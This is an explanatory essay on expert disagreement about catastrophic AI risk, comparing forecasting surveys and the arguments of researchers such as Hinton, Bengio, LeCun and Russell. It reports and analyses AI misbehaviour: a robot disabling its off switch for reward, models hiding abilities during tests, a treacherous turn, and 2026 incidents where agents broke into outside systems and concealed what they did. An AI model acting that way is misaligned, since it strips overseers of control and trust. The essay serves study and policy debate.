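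The two groups disagreed about what would follow and how soon, but much of their dispute about this century was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40 percent chance that AI would do severe harm, and the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance. Severe harm meant extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

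The two sides also started from different precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction. Both precedents are real, and data about AI models will not show which one fits. But the sceptics did say they would revise their views if dangerous abilities were actually demonstrated, for example if METR or a similar group found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The break-ins of 2026 are related evidence, but they do not meet that test.

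The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across 38 of the tournament's shorter-run questions, and that individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. For instance, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But people's accuracy on the short-run questions was unrelated to their views on long-run risk, so we can't tell from these results whether to prefer the estimate of 3 percent or 0.38 percent.

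A follow-up to the tournament suggests that both groups would now give higher estimates of extinction risk. When the institute asked many of the participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. If AGI is coming sooner than they thought in 2022, then by their own reasoning they should be more concerned.

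### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's newer project, known as LEAP, which began that year. Its monthly surveys track what computer scientists, economists and technologists believe about AI, and why. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question from its first round about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, where level 8 represents a technology as important as electricity. These changes are small, but they can't come from a change in who answered.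 The superforecasters also moved closer to the experts without any organised debate.

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about major risks. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports, panel members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe with the tournament's threshold, more than 10 percent of people dead within five years. They did so for two possible worlds. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median forecasts were:

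| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are conditional forecasts, so neither row is the panel's estimate of the actual risk, which also depends on how likely each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that, in the first wave, the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that events had come closest to the rapid scenario, 28 percent to choose the slow one, and 49 percent to choose a moderate one. If we treat those shares as probabilities and assume that the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2 and 10 percent, the overall risk by 2100 is between about 4 percent (0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 2) and about 8 percent (0.72 × 10 + 0.28 × 2). This range is very rough, because the shares date from 2025 and a predicted share of votes isn't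 a probability, as the institute conceded when it reworded its results.

Even the slow scenario includes considerable progress. As the panel first described it, AI in 2030 could do about half of the freelance software jobs that took an experienced person eight hours in 2025. The 2 percent estimate therefore doesn't cover a world in which AI stops improving.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because faster AI progress would give governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how severe a disaster would become. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Jensen Huang makes the same assumption when he compares AI with cars.

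The experts do expect smaller disasters. LEAP asked about the chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the public at 35 percent. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both give a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2035. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about an event of this size, although in the tournament they had been far less worried about AI killing a tenth of humanity. They seem confident that AI can do serious harm but less sure that the harm can grow without limit.

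In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI alone. In that world, the experts attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI, compared with about 30 percent in the slow one. They gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because both were already on the market.

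A month later LEAP asked about benefits under the same scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress.

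The harms and benefits of rapid AI progress are closer in size than either side of the public debate tends to admit. Rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance that at least 800 million people die, or 64 million expected deaths. Saving about 1.1 million lives a year from three diseases would take nearly sixty years to offset those deaths, though giving everyone ten more years of life would offset them much sooner. Slowing down could therefore lead to many deaths as well as prevent them, and the balance depends on whether society can reduce the risk without losing the benefits.

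### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Repeating this should clear up misunderstandings and keep famous members from swaying the rest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. They worked on AI risk in universities, industry, government or civil society. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

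Participants rated 24 risks, from loss of privacy to weapons. For each, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards, the average participant gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm.

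| Risk | No new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers deception, weapons design, hacking and an AI's ability to copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI with the wrong goals, or an accident. This includes the two routes to disaster that worry people most.

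Participants expected less harm from every risk if pragmatic safeguards were in place, which the study describes only as cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. Five risks still stayed above 10 percent: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None fell below 5 percent. The participants evidently believe that ordinary precautions could remove roughly half of the worst danger. But the highest estimates had the most room to fall, and each participant had to imagine what the precautions were. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work.

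Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into one overall chance, because the risks overlap and one disaster could count under several headings. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent. With the overlap, the figures show only that the overall chance is at least 21.5 percent, the highest for any single risk.

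### Why 15 percent and 21.5 percent do not fit together

LEAP's experts put the chance of their smaller harm event by 2050 at 62 percent and, if it happens, the chance that it comes by 2031 at 25 percent. Together, these estimates imply about a 15.5 percent chance of the event by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5 percent.

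The LEAP figure should be higher than the Delphi figure. LEAP's event requires only 50 deaths, while the Delphi study's catastrophe requires more than a million, and the financial threshold is $100 billion in both. LEAP's event can also have any AI-related cause, and it has slightly longer to happen. Sampling error explains little of the discrepancy, since the 95 percent confidence interval around the Delphi figure runs from 16.9 to 26.4.

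Intangible harm must explain part of the difference. If AI helped a ruler to end democracy in many countries without killing anyone, that would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in LEAP. For the two numbers to agree, more than a quarter of the 21.5 percent would have to come from such disasters, and more still once you add the other 23 risks. People answering the Delphi question may also have added up small harms, because Saeri and colleagues asked how much harm a risk would cause over five years, whereas LEAP's question was about an event. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, so losses from thousands of separate frauds could pass $100 billion by 2030 if AI played a part in enough of them.

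The studies also summarise their answers differently. LEAP reports medians, while the Delphi study reports means, and the two can differ widely. If ten experts answer 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 55 and 60 percent, their mean is 21.5 percent but their median is 10. Saeri and colleagues say that their participants disagreed most about how much weight to give to catastrophe, so the typical participant's figure could be well below the study's mean.

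Asking participants to spread points over five boxes may have raised the smallest probabilities, which would help explain why none of the 24 very different risks fell below 5 percent. Someone with no idea who divides the points evenly will put 20 on "catastrophic". The participants were not simply dividing them evenly, because that would give an average severity of 3 on the study's five-point scale, and dangerous capabilities scored 3.49.

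Finally, the panels drew on different kinds of people. Everyone in the Delphi study worked on AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. Many of LEAP's economists and technologists work in other fields. An extreme example of selection is a February 2026 survey of people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. It asked them for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent.

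The question didn't specify AI as the cause, and it included disempowerment as well as extinction. One respondent put extinction itself below 10 percent. The group's median date for AGI was 2033, even though its definition included physical jobs. LEAP's experts gave a later date, 2050, for AI that does only non-physical work. The organisers had invited people who already took the danger seriously, so the 25 percent mainly shows what the people closest to the problem believe.

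Timing can't explain why LEAP's estimate was lower than the Delphi study's. LEAP's members answered about seven months later, after further progress in AI, which should have raised their estimate.

So the difference between 15 and 21.5 percent may not reflect any real disagreement about the future. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, because the same people used the same threshold and format for every answer. LEAP's finding that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely is therefore more useful than its 10 percent estimate, as is the Delphi panel's belief that safeguards would nearly halve the risk from dangerous capabilities than its 21.5 percent estimate. A minister who hears "a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030" without the threshold may picture hundreds of millions of deaths. LEAP's experts put the chance of that many deaths at 1 percent even if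 AI progress is rapid, and at less than a tenth of a percent if it is slow.

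## Why leading researchers disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed only around 2023. Hinton had previously thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. Both men now think AI could lead to human extinction. LeCun isn't worried about that "at all", Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The three have much the same training, so that can't explain why they disagree.

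Researchers call their personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0 percent for LeCun, through about 50 percent for Hinton, to almost 100 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton more often says 10 to 20 percent. He has explained that his own reasoning puts the chance above 50 percent, but he lowers his estimate because colleagues he respects disagree.

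Large gaps like these can grow out of smaller ones. For loss of control to end in catastrophe, AI systems would have to form goals that conflict with ours, and people would have to fail to correct this in time. The systems would then have to turn their abilities into power over the world, before any smaller disaster had prompted people to act. Suppose one researcher gives each of these four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and another gives each step 30 percent. The first arrives at 41 percent and the second at 0.8 percent. They differ by a factor of fifty, although neither is certain about any single step. (Misuse skips the first step, since a person supplies the bad goal.)

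### Will AI systems form goals that conflict with ours?

Stuart Russell often says that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, and in October 2019 he argued about this with LeCun and Bengio in a public exchange on Facebook. LeCun had written that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as social animals. Russell answered with a toy example, given here with added numbers. A robot earns one point for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a 1 percent chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person. Its expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it. A robot that maximises points will therefore press the button, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

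LeCun replied that nobody competent would leave the objective like that. If the robot loses 100 points for harming anyone, pressing the button leaves it with a net loss of 99 points, so it risks being switched off instead. He compared such penalties to the laws that restrain companies.

LeCun's penalty solves the toy example, but it covers only the harms its designer thought of. A robot that still gains from staying on has a reason to look for a harm the designer missed, such as locking the person out of the room. Developers also can't write a penalty directly into the goals of today's models, which they shape only indirectly, through rewards. LeCun's safeguard therefore needs more control over a system's goals than current training gives. He might well agree, since he has long said that large language models are the wrong design and that engineers should build in explicit objectives and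 guardrails.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the idea that a machine could be both brilliant and literal-minded. Replying to Russell in the *New York Times* in 2019, she argued that general intelligence can't be neatly separated from common sense and an understanding of people. On this view, a machine that got rid of the population to meet a climate target would not be very intelligent.

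The usual reply is that understanding what people want is different from wanting it too, as a con man who understands his victims shows. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reports in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and "knowingly violate safety instructions". If the panel is right about "knowingly", the agents understood the instructions and broke them anyway. This counts against Mitchell's argument, though she could answer that these agents are still far from the general intelligence she was writing about.

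In 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would try to start a nuclear war. He gave it a pretend function for doing so, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans cause most of them. However he worded the request, the model never called the function and instead suggested things like a publicity campaign. The result is reassuring about chatbots, which pick up a good deal of ordinary morality from human writing, but less so about agents that developers have since trained, with rewards for success, to keep working at difficult tasks.

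### Can people detect and correct the problem in time?

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that developers can adjust language models so they don't give dangerous answers. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, according to a Korean-language report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

Engineers made jets, a dangerous technology, very safe, but a wing behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, and an AI model may not. In its first general report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that models may recognise when somebody is testing them and that they are capable of deception, so a model could hide a dangerous ability during the test. AI companies also design most of the tests their own models have to pass. The panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control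 of highly autonomous systems "are lacking".

It does see promise in two techniques. One is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which helps only if that reasoning actually determines the answer. The other is to train a second program on the model's internal activity to predict whether its answers are honest. Outside evaluators can use the second technique on a closed model only if its developer gives them access to its internals. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, also draws on aviation, which became safer through incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. Unlike LeCun, she thinks those practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

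Ng and Hinton disagree about which precedent to use for controlling AI that is more capable than people. Ng told the US Senate in 2023 that people already control things far more powerful than any individual, such as corporations and nation states. Hinton says he knows of hardly any case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, except for a baby and its mother. Neither comparison fits well. Corporations consist of people, who work at human speed and can refuse an order or go to the police. A mother responds to her baby because evolution made her care about it, and nobody has yet made a machine that reliably cares about anyone. Hinton himself proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts in August 2025, and by then he no longer expected people to stay in charge of much smarter systems by being stronger.

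Russell has a more exact proposal, which is that a machine should pursue what people want but remain unsure what that is. In 2016 he founded a research centre at Berkeley to work on what it calls "provably beneficial" AI, according to Bove. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper he wrote with three colleagues, shows why this design could help.

Imagine that a robot is considering an action. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance that it costs her 12. It has three options:

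- It can act at once, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can wait and let her decide. She allows the action if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch in her hands. In general, if U is the action's unknown value to her, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the better of the first two options. But this result depends on the robot being uncertain about the action's value and on her judging it well. If the robot becomes certain that the action is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting. If she decides wrongly half the time, waiting is worth only 0.6, and the robot does better by ignoring her. Her judgment is the more worrying condition, because people will be worst at judging a system's plans when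 the system is much more capable than they are.

Bengio would rather avoid the problem, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. Such a system might also monitor agents that other people build. But it can't stop people from building them, and companies want agents because they do more of the work.

### Does capability turn quickly into power over the world?

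Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may become very capable but doubt that this will transform the world overnight. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. It rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species. A laboratory can announce an invention in a day, but hospitals and banks take years to rely on it, and they move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

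They have since moved somewhat closer to their opponents. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still think the pace of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, they expect clinical trials to still take years. They complain that many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, assume a superintelligence would simply overcome such obstacles.

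History offers them some support. The UN panel notes that electricity reached factories decades before it made them clearly more productive, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. It also reports that in the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect, so institutions evidently matter. Yet the panel also notes that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of their new code. AI is therefore spreading fast in the companies that build it, which is where the runaway improvement I. J. Good described would begin.

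Whether that argument works depends partly on what sort of research AI can do. In a project that Kapoor and Narayanan work on, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. The UN panel cites a benchmark on which agents outperform human researchers at engineering tasks of up to two hours but succeed less often at eight-hour tasks. It treats such results as a lower bound because the models have improved since. These findings favour the slower view for now, but AI's abilities are still changing.

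The bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly restrain people who follow the rules, which is a harder problem for their argument. A poisoner can skip the clinical trials that slow a drug company, and an AI agent can break into a bank's network without waiting for the bank to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore protects society better from sudden upheaval than from attack. Attackers still face physical obstacles and defenders with AI of their own, so part of the argument holds, most strongly for biological weapons and least for cyberattacks.

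### Will warnings come before disaster?

LeCun told his audience in Seoul that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear and rule over humanity. He also said that today's AI isn't clever enough to control anyone, because outside mathematics and software development it mostly reproduces what people already know. Software is a large exception, since writing it is much of the work of building AI and of breaking into computers. But LeCun's main point is that progress is gradual. If so, small failures should come before big ones, as Jensen Huang assumes when he compares AI with cars.

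Gradual causes can have sudden effects, as when the water behind a dam rises slowly for months and then the dam fails in an afternoon. Similarly, an AI system might behave well only until people can no longer stop it, which Grey and Segerie call a treacherous turn. This could happen without a sudden jump in ability, once gradual improvement brings the system to the point where resisting people serves its goals better than obeying them.

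Because AI agents may hide their misbehaviour, a period with few known incidents is also hard to interpret. Suppose clumsy agents misbehave 100 times in a year and their developers catch 90 cases. A few years later, more skilful agents misbehave 100 times in a year and the developers catch 10. Known incidents have fallen by almost 90 percent, but the agents are behaving no better than before. A fall in known incidents is good news only if people have an independent reason to think they would still notice misbehaviour.

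Marc Andreessen has asked what observation could prove the worried side wrong, and his question applies to this argument. Researchers could test how well hidden flaws can be detected, for example by training a model to hide a known flaw and seeing whether a separate team finds it. If auditors kept finding such flaws as models improved, the alarmed researchers ought to worry less.

Governments that wait for better evidence may get it too late to act, a problem the UN panel calls the evidence dilemma. The panel says the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests harder tests and monitoring after release as ways to get the evidence sooner.

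### How the two sides read the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents in tests gained unauthorised access to systems outside the companies that were testing them. Both sides found confirmation in this.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents and calls them "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the companies designed the containment badly because many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. Forlini reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed OpenAI's management for the break-in at Hugging Face, and that an OpenAI safety researcher named the laboratories' poor grasp of security as a main reason why AI might do great harm.

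Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, sees the same incident very differently. The conditions for loss of control are a misaligned goal, capability and opportunity, and he said that this summer "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory". He added that misaligned goals had been observed in other cases too, so the incident raised serious questions about how companies train their agents.

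The panel as a whole accepts much of both readings. It says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that training can produce agents that pursue their own goals and conceal what they do, because safeguards that work today might fail against agents that understand and plan around them.

Bad containment explains why the agents could reach other people's systems, but not why they tried. LeCun says they were carrying out their task. That is less comforting than he intends, because Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that do just what they were told and cause harm nobody wanted along the way. LeCun and Bengio seem to agree more about what happened than about what to call it, but their main dispute is over the remedy. If LeCun is right, competent security engineers can fix the problem and will still be able to in the future. Bengio's view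 implies that better containment gives companies more time, but that they also have to change how they train agents.

The incidents can't show which researchers are right about the future. The summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a study by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. According to the summary, stopping the agents in these incidents doesn't show that people will be able to stop more capable ones.

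LeCun also attacks his opponents' motives. He says that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, and calls Dario Amodei "deluded". Many safety researchers do come from that movement, which is a reason not to count their opinions as independent. But LeCun has a stake too, because his new company, AMI Labs, is betting on a different kind of AI. It would suit him if the current kind turned out to be limited and harmless.

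### Tools or agents: Field's survey

Most researchers don't debate these questions in public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind their estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from 42 earlier interviews in which AI experts gave their objections to the case for worrying about AI.

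| Statement | Agreed, all | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
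| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off, that the risks are overstated, and that AGI should come soon. People in the other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected self-preservation to emerge, and wanted more caution. These beliefs don't have to go together, since someone could easily think that AIs will have goals but that we can still switch them off. If people who give a high answer to one of the four questions tend to give high answers to the rest, that helps explain why researchers' final estimates differ so much.

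The groups came closest to agreeing on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge, with averages of 3.71 for safety researchers and 3.35 for academics. They were furthest apart on whether risks are overstated and on the off switch. In this sample, researchers disagreed less about whether AI will develop dangerous drives than about whether people can deal with them.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. The best known was the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI reliably pursue human values, which 47 percent knew well or fairly well. The figure was 23 percent for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and 21 percent for instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Another 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The paper's abstract says that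 only 21 percent "had heard of" it, which understates respondents' familiarity with the term. The least familiar idea, at 8 percent, was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

Respondents who knew these ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

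Field's data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The 15 percent is about four people. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field did the study, and they naturally knew the terms and were worried. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

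The survey included an experiment that could have supported Field's case. Each respondent read either one of three short warnings, including one by Russell, or a short news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Those who read a warning became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to rule out chance. This fits the results of the forecasting tournament, where months of argument changed hardly anyone's mind. But respondents read for only five minutes, so the experiment doesn't show that better information would never persuade anyone.

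The two clusters are tendencies, and many people don't fit them. Since 77 percent said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent said the risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, has also publicly combined doubt with concern. In *Should we worry more about short-term AI risk or long-term AI risk?*, he wrote in early 2023 that ChatGPT was only dimly related to AGI. He still regarded it as a dress rehearsal that had gone badly, and his doubts about the technology made him more nervous about the people selling it. He could no longer decide whether the short-term or the long-term risks worried him more.

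### What the official assessments conclude

Two international bodies have tried to state what the evidence supports. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio and colleagues judged that AI could not yet cause a severe loss of control. They based this judgement on evidence from before December 2025, which predates the incidents. They also recorded the disagreement over whether the worst future outcomes are plausible.

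The UN panel's members include two people each from the United States and China and one from Russia. Its July report says that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence is accumulating of cases in which they already do. It also says that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". When the panel released the report, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it grows more capable, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). LeCun could agree with Bengio's statement and still not be alarmed, because science can't guarantee the safety of most things. The lack of a guarantee matters more to someone who already thinks the harm is fairly likely.

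The panel's job includes recording disagreements, but it handles disagreement among its own members differently from the safety report. It describes its findings as a "broad consensus" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point, but it doesn't identify who doubts which findings. It is more careful about AI that speeds up AI research, saying only that "some forecasters" expect this to accelerate progress.

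Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be. It is still evidence, because dozens of other people from countries with opposing interests had to accept the wording. The UN panel's September study defines loss of control more loosely than the safety report does, as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The incidents of 2026 arguably meet that definition, but they fall well short of the safety report's.

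## Where leaders and researchers agree and differ

Politicians, company heads and researchers have mostly answered different questions in different years, which makes it hard to tell how much they disagree. The table shows what each group has said on four points. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Group | Chance of catastrophe | When advanced AI arrives | Slow down? | More safety work? |
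|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | — | — | Call for Control: no pause requested; US opposes one (Sept 2026) | Call for Control: mandatory testing (Sept 2026) |
| Company heads | Musk: 10–20%, annihilation (Mar 2025); Amodei: 25%, "really, really badly" (Sept 2025); Huang: 0% by 2030 (Sept 2026) | Musk: smarter than all humans combined by 2030 (Jan 2026) | Amodei, Altman, Musk: yes (Sept 2026); Huang: only labs that feel out of control (Aug 2026) | — |
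| Surveyed researchers | 5%, extremely bad outcome if HLMI arrives (Oct 2023) | Even chance of HLMI by 2047 (Oct 2023) | 35% slower, 27% same, 39% faster (Oct 2023); over half would slow or stop frontier AI (2026) | 70% yes (Oct 2023) |
| Superforecasters | 0.38%, extinction by 2100 (2022) | — | — | AI first for an extra $10,000 (2022) |
| LEAP's experts | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid: over a tenth of humanity dead by 2100 (June 2026) | 2050, non-physical work only (2025–26) | — | — |
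| US public | — | — | Majority: AI is advancing too quickly (2026) | 70% of voters: extinction risk a global priority (July 2023) |

The company heads' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ more from one another than the groups' typical answers do. In October 2023, the month of the researchers' survey, Amodei put the chance at 10 to 25 percent, at least double the typical researcher's 5 percent. Progress in AI since the survey therefore can't fully explain why the 25 percent he gave almost two years later was higher than the researchers' answer. He was one of the more worried people in his field but not an outlier, since 38 percent of the researchers also said 10 percent or more.

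People who run AI companies also tend to expect advanced AI sooner than researchers do. ControlAI quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2025 that there was an even chance of AGI within three years. The researchers' date for HLMI is 19 years later. Part of the gap arises because HLMI is a stricter standard than AGI and because the researchers answered 15 months earlier.

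Company heads and researchers both seem to have moved towards slowing down since 2023, although the newer survey asked researchers a narrower question.

The groups agree most about safety work, where they argue mainly over who should do it and enforce it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes three proposals made within two weeks in July. Demis Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Amodei wanted mandatory testing and tighter controls on chips. Huang argued that open models give defenders more tools against hackers.

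### What they have signed together

Joint statements show some of what leaders and researchers agree on, because both have signed the same words. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories are committed to the view that extinction is possible and that reducing the risk deserves high priority, but not to any probability, date or remedy. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Bill Gates, US congressman Ted Lieu and several Chinese professors. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post from the day the statement was released, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta.

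Two other statements would have restricted the companies much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk signed it, but no major AI company complied (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*).

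In October 2025 the same institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, along with Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former president of Ireland. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft did not sign, according to Futurism's *Steves Unite*. O'Brien reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote to the heads of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign.

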